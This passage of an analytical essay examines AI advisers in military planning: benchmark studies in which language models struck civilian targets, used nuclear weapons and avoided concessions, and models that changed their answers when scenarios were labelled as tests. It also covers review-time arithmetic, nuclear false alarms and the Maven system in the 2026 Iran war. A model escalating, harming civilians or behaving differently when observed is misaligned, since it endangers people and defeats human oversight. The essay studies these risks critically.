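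The sentence also changed the models' priorities. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 when it was included, mostly because success and domestic support counted for less. An army that learned how its AI adviser behaves from openly labelled tests could therefore get different advice in a war. The sentence was unusually blunt and the scenarios were bare, so a more realistic test might produce a smaller effect.

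Even without such a cue, a model may not answer consistently. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios in many versions, and put every prompt to each model five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows varied answers, and they had no human answers for comparison. Still, an officer who changed a recommendation from a nuclear threat to restraint on identical facts would have to explain why. These results concern language models that recommend plans; an image classifier usually gives the same picture the same label every time.

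Differences between people matter most when many units use the same product. If three brigade staffs each miss a certain kind of hidden vehicle one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three miss it together one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same model and similar images, they may all miss it together one time in ten. An enemy who discovers what the software overlooks could exploit it along the whole front. Talbert cites public reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces, and the side that fell for them lost about half its strength.

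Human errors are not always independent either. On the *Vincennes*, none of the eighteen people in the command crew disagreed with the computer. Models can also differ from one another, and in the nuclear crisis scenarios Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 possible pairs. An army could restore some variety by running several models side by side, though it would lose some of the simplicity it wanted from a single system. Of the three claims, this one gives the best reason to treat software differently from a staff, and it is strongest for an army that standardises on one adviser.

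### Using AI to widen the choice

AI might also be used to add options when commanders are considering too few. French and Lindsay propose that armed forces use AI as an option generator, which would present several courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks and leave the choice to people. Stress narrows attention and makes people believe they have only two options, and software that lists others could counteract this.

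French and Lindsay's proposal includes warnings as well as plans. In Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, American marines killed 24 unarmed civilians. According to an analysis the two philosophers cite, the marines failed to notice that a car at the scene was riding too high to be loaded with explosives. A system could have reported that the car carried no heavy load, or reminded the marines that their rules forbade firing unless fired upon. French and Lindsay also say the system must never offer only one course of action, because it then becomes "the voice of authority".

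Talbert wants military doctrine to go further and specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. Without such a requirement, a system could satisfy the rule against single options by offering three ways of bombing the same building. Wood and colleagues also warn that the way a system frames its options can undermine careful judgement, and a longer list does not remove that effect.

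Developers of planning tools mostly have aims other than challenging a commander's view. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) presents such tools as a way to make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate, and mentions shrinking armed forces as another reason to automate. A tool built for those aims will tend to produce a good plan quickly, but the aims give developers no particular reason to make it offer an unwelcome alternative.

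Jensen and colleagues came close to testing whether current models could supply the missing options. They added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions and invited the models to propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers on nuclear crises and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions. All 14 proposals on arms control were for cooperation under conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and not cooperating had left out. Most of the 40 proposals combined existing options or attached conditions to them, so the gain in variety was modest. Even so, a condition can matter a great deal. Waiting until the tractor has left the lane before attacking the howitzer changes the plan only slightly, but it could save the driver's life.

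### What language models chose in simulated conflicts

The value of an option generator depends on the options it tends to produce, and researchers have begun to measure those tendencies. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts at the University of Oxford using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each simulation was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and six copies of one model played rival nations for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation could take three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes.

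Drinkall used four measures. The first two are the number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, and the number on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations. The other two are based on expected civilian deaths. Drinkall estimated these for each type of civilian or dual-use target by averaging the deaths in three historical attacks, which gave 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. One measure is the average expected deaths over a model's strikes, and the other is the average over only the worst strike in each simulation.

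| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one sixth | 14.77 |

The only statistically clear difference between the models is in the number of civilian strikes by LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and all three models barely differed on dual-use targets. Across all models, the average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If the model were an advisory tool, the procurement office that chose it would help determine which attacks a commander gets to consider.

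The absolute numbers deserve less weight. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. The six nations could take up to 252 actions between them per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 struck a civilian target in only about one of every 70 actions if it used them all. Drinkall did not compare the models with human players, and the models acted for themselves instead of advising anyone. All three models are also several generations old.

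*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of instances where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Large open models scored between 76% and 82%. Small models that can run on a laptop near the front scored between 31% and 39%, and compressing them to save memory made them worse. One weakness is that all three graders were also among the models tested, but this could hardly explain a gap that large.

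Models that named more of the applicable constraints also broke fewer of them, and Li and colleagues infer that most violations come from failing to notice a constraint at all. A plan from such a model might omit the hospital entirely, and would not present it as a risk for the commander to weigh. At the best model's rate, twelve proposals with one legal constraint each would contain about one violation on average. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on military law and ethics rules and also found critical gaps.

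In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest option they did choose, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9% of all actions. If models like these drew up a commander's shortlist, concessions might be missing from it even though nobody had forbidden them.

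GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, while Claude escalated to about the same level either way. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. But if an adviser reacts to deadlines as GPT-5.2 did, a commander in a hurry would receive more forceful proposals just when she has the least time to look for alternatives.

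## Where the time saved by AI goes

Suppose an enemy column is an hour's drive from a bridge that refugees are also using, and a division commander has to decide whether to blow up the bridge before the column arrives. Her staff needs 50 minutes to observe and orient, which means working out what is in the column, who else is on the road and what else might stop the enemy. That leaves her 10 minutes to decide. Now suppose the division has AI software that does the staff's part in 10 minutes.

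Whether the commander now has more time to think depends on the deadline. If it stays at 60 minutes, she has 50 minutes to decide, 40 more than before. If it drops to 12 minutes, she has 2 minutes, 8 fewer than before.

| Situation | Deadline (minutes) | Observing and orienting | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| With AI, same deadline | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| With AI, deadline at 20 minutes | 20 | 10 | 10 |
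| With AI, deadline at 12 minutes | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The commander gains time to decide as long as her deadline shrinks by less than the 40 minutes the software saves. The enemy column might drive faster than expected. Her superiors, who know that the analysis now takes 10 minutes, might want her answer sooner. They might also give her five such decisions an hour instead of one, which leaves 12 minutes for each. Any of these changes could leave her with 2 minutes after the analysis, and her superiors would be responsible for the last two.

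Armed forces are buying tools to speed up targeting. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on one of them. Such a tool meets the time condition only if the commander keeps some of the minutes it saves.

### What the slow part was for

The table treats all minutes for deciding as equal, but 10 minutes after 50 minutes of staff work may be worth more than 10 minutes with a finished recommendation. Ogîgău-Neamțiu describes the standard planning process, in which a staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, plays them through and compares them before the commander approves one. The process is slow and assumes that there is enough time, but officers who have played through the destruction of the bridge know what went wrong in the versions they rejected.

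Stewart and Hinds (2023), a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue in *Algorithms of war* that nobody can outsource this understanding. They quote General Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". A planner who receives a plan from software without having worked on it will probably know less about the situation and the people in it. This argument draws on staff practice and has no measurements to support it. If it is right, some of the deliberation used to happen during the 50 minutes, and the commander needs part of her 40 extra minutes to replace it. She would then break even at a deadline somewhat longer than 20 minutes.

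Some information also takes time to come into existence. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life, which is who is usually around a place and when they come and go. The Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city, so even software that could search old footage of Kabul in seconds would not have found the current pattern. Establishing it required watching the place over time.

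Stewart and Hinds doubt that AI will free time for tactical patience, the soldiers' term for holding back before using force. They argue that a slower pace helps at every step, because it lets a force see more, understand more and find other options, such as warning civilians or not attacking. Their doubt seems justified for observing a target, which AI cannot speed up. It is less convincing for the hours of routine work that AI can take over, because a commander could use those hours to keep a drone over a house. Whether she does depends on her orders and on what else the drone is needed for.

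### Minutes per recommendation

In an office that reviews recommendations all day, volume matters more than any single deadline. The average review time is:

review time = reviewers × minutes on duty ÷ recommendations

Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes a day between them. If they receive 48 recommendations a day, they can spend 100 minutes on each. If software raises the number to 960, they have 5 minutes for each. Getting back to 100 minutes would take 200 reviewers, and a shortage of people is one of the reasons armed forces give for wanting AI.

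Faster analysis shortens the review only if it leads to more recommendations, because the formula does not include the software's speed. The force decides how many recommendations to send to the reviewers, so it could stay at 48 a day and use the software to prepare each one better.

Five minutes is also a best case. It assumes that reviewers work without breaks, discussion or delays in loading video. If two people have to examine every recommendation, the time available for each falls to two and a half minutes. Reviewers could divide their time unevenly, spending 2 minutes on each of 900 easy recommendations and 50 minutes on each of 60 hard ones, which also adds up to 4,800 minutes. This would be sensible, but somebody has to tell the easy cases from the hard ones before anyone has looked closely. The quickest way is to use the software's own confidence scores, but then a wrong recommendation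 with a high score would get only 2 minutes of review.

### Inherent and self-imposed pressure

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish two sources of time pressure in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. Pressure is inherent when the event sets the deadline, as with a nuclear missile, which typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch. It is self-imposed (they say "induced") when superiors expect people to keep up with the software. They cite press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza as an example.

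Commanders can distinguish inherent time pressure from self-imposed pressure by asking what happens if a decision comes ten minutes late. The pressure is inherent if the enemy column gets across the bridge, but self-imposed if the office finishes 958 recommendations instead of 960. Many cases are mixed. The howitzer at the edge of the wood will drive off after twelve minutes whatever the brigade does, but the brigade chose to attack it there and could wait for another chance.

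A general can order an end to self-imposed time pressure, but the force will then carry out fewer attacks. When the pressure is inherent in the threat, the force can only prepare its people better or try to detect the threat sooner.

Amoroso and colleagues want one standard to cover both. Diplomats and lawyers have long discussed "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, and the three scholars propose extending it to decision support. The people who decide would have to be in a position to:

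- check whether what the AI has perceived is true;
- form a considered judgement of its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter out information and advice.

This rests on the idea that a human should be a fail-safe who catches errors the system cannot. A reviewer who has no time to find errors cannot do this, even if nothing happens without her signature. Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in scepticism. They would like these measures included in a treaty or, failing that, in military manuals.

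Germany and France drew up their conditions for human control with autonomous functions in mind, so the extended version would fill a gap. However, it sets no minimum time for review, and its advice on interfaces suits self-imposed pressure far better than inherent pressure. A forced two-minute pause before each approval would be a good safeguard for the office with 960 recommendations, but it could be fatal when a missile is already in the air.

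### Buying time in nuclear early warning

Inherent time pressure is most severe in nuclear early warning. A US president would have tens of minutes at best to choose a response to an incoming attack, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. Governments promise that AI in this field will only advise. War on the Rocks reports that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

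Supporters of AI say it would give leaders more time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, spoke of more "decision space", with a human decision always in the loop (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software might help by comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, combining satellite and radar data, and detecting faulty sensors.

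In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that displays new data on space and missile threats within 5 seconds, and ideally within 2 (*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, 2026). Its alerts must suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process, so the Pentagon could buy the software to advise people and later use it to automate more of the work.

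Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time. Tests can show that a system rarely makes mistakes, but not whether a particular alarm is one of them. Machine-learning systems also make errors that no human would make, and people often cannot tell how they reached a result. With so much at stake, someone would have to check every alarm, which could use up the minutes saved.

Even rare errors matter when an AI system assesses many events. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile events (Podvig, 2023, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*). An AI system that wrongly labelled one in a thousand of these events as an attack would raise about two false alarms a year. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so every alarm up to now would have been false, but people would still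 have had to check each one.

Existing warning computers also raise alarms that people have to check, so AI saves time only if its alarms come earlier by more than the extra time they take to check. If an AI alarm came four minutes earlier and took three minutes longer to check, leaders would still gain a minute. Amoroso and colleagues measure neither the earlier warning nor the extra checking time, so they show only that the gain could vanish. Leaders might also spend the time gained reading, because AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis, as Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*.

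### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

The Soviet Union once tried to gain time in much the same way, with satellites. Its ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes. Satellites that watched the American missile fields were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

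Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow responsible for validating satellite warnings of missile launches. A siren went off, and the screen showed an American launch, rated at the highest level of reliability. Four more warnings followed. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that there was no rule on how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left the country's leaders with less time. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes nothing had happened, and he knew he had been right. Forden and colleagues think that clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

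Petrov's reputation as the man who saved the world is probably exaggerated. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, Podvig told Korducki (2025) that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and that Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. Petrov could not order or prevent a launch. But he had to decide within minutes whether to believe a machine, as an officer using advisory AI must.

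Petrov had several reasons for his doubts. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so five made no sense. The alarm also looked too clear, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that a real one could have done so under the circumstances. Another group of operators told him that they had registered no missiles. He also knew the software well, as deputy head of the department that worked on its algorithms, and the system had gone into service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov also pointed to his civilian education, which none of his colleagues on the team had. He said they were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders.

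Petrov knew most of what he based his decision on before the siren sounded, so most of it took no time that night. His decision resembles what the psychologist Gary Klein found among experienced commanders. According to Ogîgău-Neamțiu's summary, they recognise a familiar pattern and test one response in their heads instead of comparing several. People with the right experience can therefore still use judgement under a short deadline. The method fails when a situation differs from the familiar pattern in a way that is hard to see. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm would have misled him. He put his chances of being right at 50-50.

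At first, the lack of radar confirmation was only weak evidence of a false alarm, because radar would have picked up real missiles minutes later than the satellites, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* points out. For much of the extra time that the satellites provided, Soviet officers had nothing to check the satellite warning against. AI that raises an alarm from the first faint signals would have the same drawback, since it would give people more time but less evidence to check the alarm against.

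The kind of software Agahi describes might have recognised the reflection if its developers had trained it on similar ones, but in 1983 the satellites were too new to have supplied such examples. A year later the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that saw the missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. A second angle can also expose errors nobody has foreseen.

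Three years before Petrov's alarm, American officers had better evidence than he did and acted on it more slowly. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed 2 incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. The officers also had data straight from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Even so, about two minutes after the first warning, they ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The central warning command gave the all-clear after three minutes, but the incident lasted 33, longer than a missile typically takes to arrive. A faulty 47-cent chip had been inserting the digit 2 into the messages. Three days later the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again.

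Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers' checklists had no option for distrusting the display, and he asks how they would have treated an assessment from a sophisticated AI. In 1980 they had time and contrary data, but they still kept the alert going for half an hour because of a display of meaningless numbers. The incident does not show that they would have believed a false alarm to the end, since nobody ordered a launch and crews can switch their engines off again.

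### The argument from the enemy's speed

A military planner could accept all this and still say that there is no choice. The argument runs:

1. The enemy is using AI to decide faster.
2. The side that decides more slowly loses.
3. Keeping up requires people to spend less time deliberating.

Therefore deliberation must shrink.

The first premise is plausible, since the major powers are all investing in such tools. The second has many supporters, including Freuding, who wants to break the adversary's decision-making cycle. Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to be decisive.

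The second premise is true of some fights. When two artillery batteries have located each other, the slower one may never get to fire. But many military decisions face no such deadline. If a factory is a candidate for next week's target list, a lawyer can spend an afternoon reviewing it without putting the war at risk. Stewart and Hinds quote a planning manual on such cases: "there can be little excuse for not taking the time to plan adequately". This applies only where acting faster brings no advantage, and a headquarters that values speed for its own sake will nearly always see one. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that deliberation shrinks when a force measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting. That can happen without any pressure from the enemy.

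Boyd's decision cycle gives the premise little support, because Boyd treated orientation as central alongside speed. In the paper *Shaping and Adapting*, Marine Corps major Tremblay complains that a simplified reading of Boyd has led to an emphasis on absolute speed at the expense of relative speed and effectiveness.

A force can gain relative speed by slowing the enemy down. Price (2023) writes in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that uncertainty and doubt make an opponent's orientation slower and worse. A commander who acts quickly on a picture she does not understand therefore brings on herself some of the confusion Boyd wanted to cause in the enemy. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd listed command failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and said institutions had responded with more and better sensors, computers and displays.

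The third premise leaves out the time AI saves elsewhere. Suppose the enemy halves its decision cycle from 60 minutes to 30. The division commander's staff now needs only 10 minutes, so she can match the enemy's pace and still deliberate for 20, twice as long as before she had AI. She can also deliberate while aircraft are on their way. If they need 40 minutes to reach the bridge, they can take off before she has decided, much as the bomber crews of 1980 started their engines without committing anyone to an attack. But the enemy may see such preparations and react.

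The enemy might respond by cutting its cycle to 18 minutes, and she might then cut hers to 15. She then has 5 minutes left, neither side has gained much on the other, and both understand less of what they are doing. Amoroso and colleagues describe deliberation time itself as becoming a weapon in this situation. A commander in such a race will find it hard to resist the argument for speed, because slowing down alone could lose her the battle. But both sides would be better off if both observed a limit, which gives states a reason to negotiate one.

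### When delay costs lives

Advocates of speed can also reply that people may die while a crew deliberates. According to InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at the same time, and the defenders have to set priorities quickly because interceptors are scarce. A crew that thinks for an extra minute may let a missile hit a block of flats, whereas firing too hastily at a decoy usually wastes only an interceptor. In this kind of air defence, it makes sense to use most of the time saved by AI to act sooner, as long as the crew can rule out an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

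On the ground a mistaken attack is more likely to kill someone, and a commander has to weigh that danger against the danger of waiting. Suppose the howitzer fires one shell a minute at a village, and each shell has a 2% chance of killing a person. Spending five minutes checking the raw video would then lead to 0.1 expected deaths. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the vehicle in the video is really a combine harvester, and that attacking it would kill the four people around it. The check would prevent 0.2 expected deaths, so it is worth doing unless it takes more than ten minutes. No commander has figures this exact, but she can often tell whether people are dying while she waits.

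The reply does little to justify large volumes of attacks, because delay leads to deaths only when the target is about to do harm. Some of the 960 recommendations a day may be to attack howitzers that are firing, and reviewers should see those first. Others may be to attack warehouses and bridges, and a reviewer can spend an hour on each of these because they will still be there afterwards.

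## Maven and the 2026 war against Iran

The American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using the Maven Smart System to plan the strikes. The invented ten-person review office received roughly that many recommendations in a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before the system existed. Enough is now public about Maven to follow a target through the system and see where people had a chance to judge it.

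### From sensor to firing order

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024. The system combines drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. For a confirmed target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or missiles that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An authorised person then approves the attack. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the software itself then sends the target data and the firing order to the artillery. The user can watch the result on the same screen.

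Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved each detection from one to the next by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that analysts spent 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it. The handovers were slow and could introduce copying errors, but they also gave several people a chance to notice something odd about each target. Using a single screen removes some of those chances.

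Proposals to strike buildings usually reach the commander by another route. A former senior defence official told the Guardian's Lowell, for *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, that specialist analysts designate a site as a possible target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. The entry is stored in a database inside Maven and may go unreviewed until planners consider a strike. The planners can then have the software generate a target list from the database, ranked, for example, by distance or probability of destruction. Years may therefore pass between the analyst's judgement and the commander's approval.

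Palantir connected Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven so that users could search its data by asking questions in plain English, get summaries of documents and have the model look for patterns across thousands of detections. Planners can also use Claude to help generate target lists. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS, which reports these figures, adds that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no measurements of either. The Trump administration has since set out to replace Claude because Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

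### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. In an early exercise, its soldiers used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open and passed the location to a Marine missile system. The transfer took 743 minutes, more than twelve hours. By 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By then, about 20 people in the corps could match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000.

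That comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023, to learn how the army got such software built. The study deliberately left out the details of how the software is used. It compares the two cells' staff numbers and, in general terms, their performance, but not how often either chose a wrong target. Units in the exercises fired live rounds at practice targets, which is a poor test of whether a cell notices civilians. The two staff numbers may also not count the same things, because the 2,000 seem to include supporting staff, whereas the 20 had outside help from at least 21 companies.

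If 2,000 people spend 3% of their time on analysis, as Cukor's percentages imply, they do as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. A cell of 20 that handled the same number of targets could give each target at most a third as much human analysis, even if the software eliminated all their other work. Cukor was not describing that cell and was probably using round numbers for effect. Still, a cut from 2,000 to 20 is hard to explain by faster paperwork alone, and the software probably took over some of the analysis too.

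Army leaders hoped to go further and use Maven to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but decide, and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The opening of the war

US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran by 5 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and more than 5,500 by 11 March. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) attributes the larger figure to the first 11 days, an average of 500 targets a day. Israel counted another 3,400 targets, which it had struck more than 6,000 times. These are early totals, and in August American military leaders were still warning Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth against prolonging large-scale operations (The Philadelphia Inquirer,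 2026).

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have confirmed the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that AI could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (quoted in DefenseScoop). But he said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot, and when. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop" (New Kerala, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026). Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (NBC Palm Springs, *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies*, 2026).

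These assurances concern authority, the first of the four conditions, and the reporting on American procedure supports them. Cooper also said that the tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". By his account, the Americans used some of the time they saved to act sooner, but he did not say how much they kept for review.

The fullest account of how targets were reviewed is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than a dozen people. During the planning, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. People have to vet every target, whether or not software proposed it. Staff nominate it, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Reviewers are also normally expected to confirm that the target is still legitimate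 in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, former officials told Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Global Security Review cites much the same sequence to rebut the charge that humans hardly review targets any more. The sequence is a fair answer to the claim that the machine decides, but it describes only what people are supposed to do. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war.

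### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. Iranian state media have put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports more than 100 children killed. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that the school had its own wall and entrances by 2016 and a play area by 2017.

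The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Munitions experts who watched a video of the attack identified a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building nearby, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. In March several news organisations reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. Sources told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, carried by KSL). President Trump first blamed Iran, but in July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible".

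The Pentagon had not published its findings by July. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April, but Central Command was holding on to it. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon intended its independent investigation to replace that review, and that the failures went back years. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) suggested that more had emerged, but it is weak evidence because Press TV belongs to the Iranian state.

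It is less certain how an entry about a naval facility remained for a decade. According to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. This is another case of the missing-option problem, but here the missing item was a fact about the target.

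Three people told CNN that senior commanders did receive a more general warning, in messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", a phrase Common Dreams repeats. The alerts were part of the software staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The commanders went ahead anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account, but it fits what others had told the Post in March.

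On this account, the commanders had the authority to refuse and their staff could have checked, but the commanders did not take the time. Comparing an old satellite image with a new one would have revealed the wall, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) considers the use of such old intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

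The attackers largely imposed the time pressure on themselves. They chose the day the war began, and a naval base cannot move. Striking many sites at once gives the enemy less time to hide and hit back, but staff could still have checked the targets in the weeks before, because surprise depends on when the missiles land.

For this reason, some analysts want commanders to do their thinking in advance. A commentary from the British think tank RUSI argues for moving human judgement from the seconds of a fast engagement to a point where people have full information and no time pressure. This is sensible advice for fixed targets, but the judgement has to be renewed because a building's use can change. The building in Minab may well have been a naval facility when it was first listed as one.

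### What part the software played

AI came under suspicion within days. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about its use, and lawmakers asked whether a human had verified that the school was a correct target. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Air Force Times reported on the question.

The public evidence so far suggests that people were mainly at fault. Albergotti's sources blame the analysts who missed the changes at the site or failed to add them to the database. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list after decades of American planning for a war with Iran. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role. No public evidence supports the claim that a language model picked out the school.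 The model's general contribution is also uncertain. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Air Force Times, citing the Post, credits "the software" with hundreds of coordinates. It is also unknown whether Maven's ranking moved the Minab entry up the list.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because image-comparison software can find small changes that people overlook. This is plausible, but under the procedure Albergotti describes, reviewers request a comparison only after they notice an anomaly. The reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect one, so they would not have requested the comparison that could have found the wall.

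Armed forces made grave targeting errors before Maven existed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. In the Minab case, Maven may have contributed indirectly by increasing the number of targets, though nobody has shown that it did. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, the Americans could have hit only about 100 targets on the first day without Maven, and reviewers would have had fewer old entries to check. But the reviewers would also have spent much of their time gathering data, and a naval base might have been among the first 100 targets anyway.

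### Minutes per target

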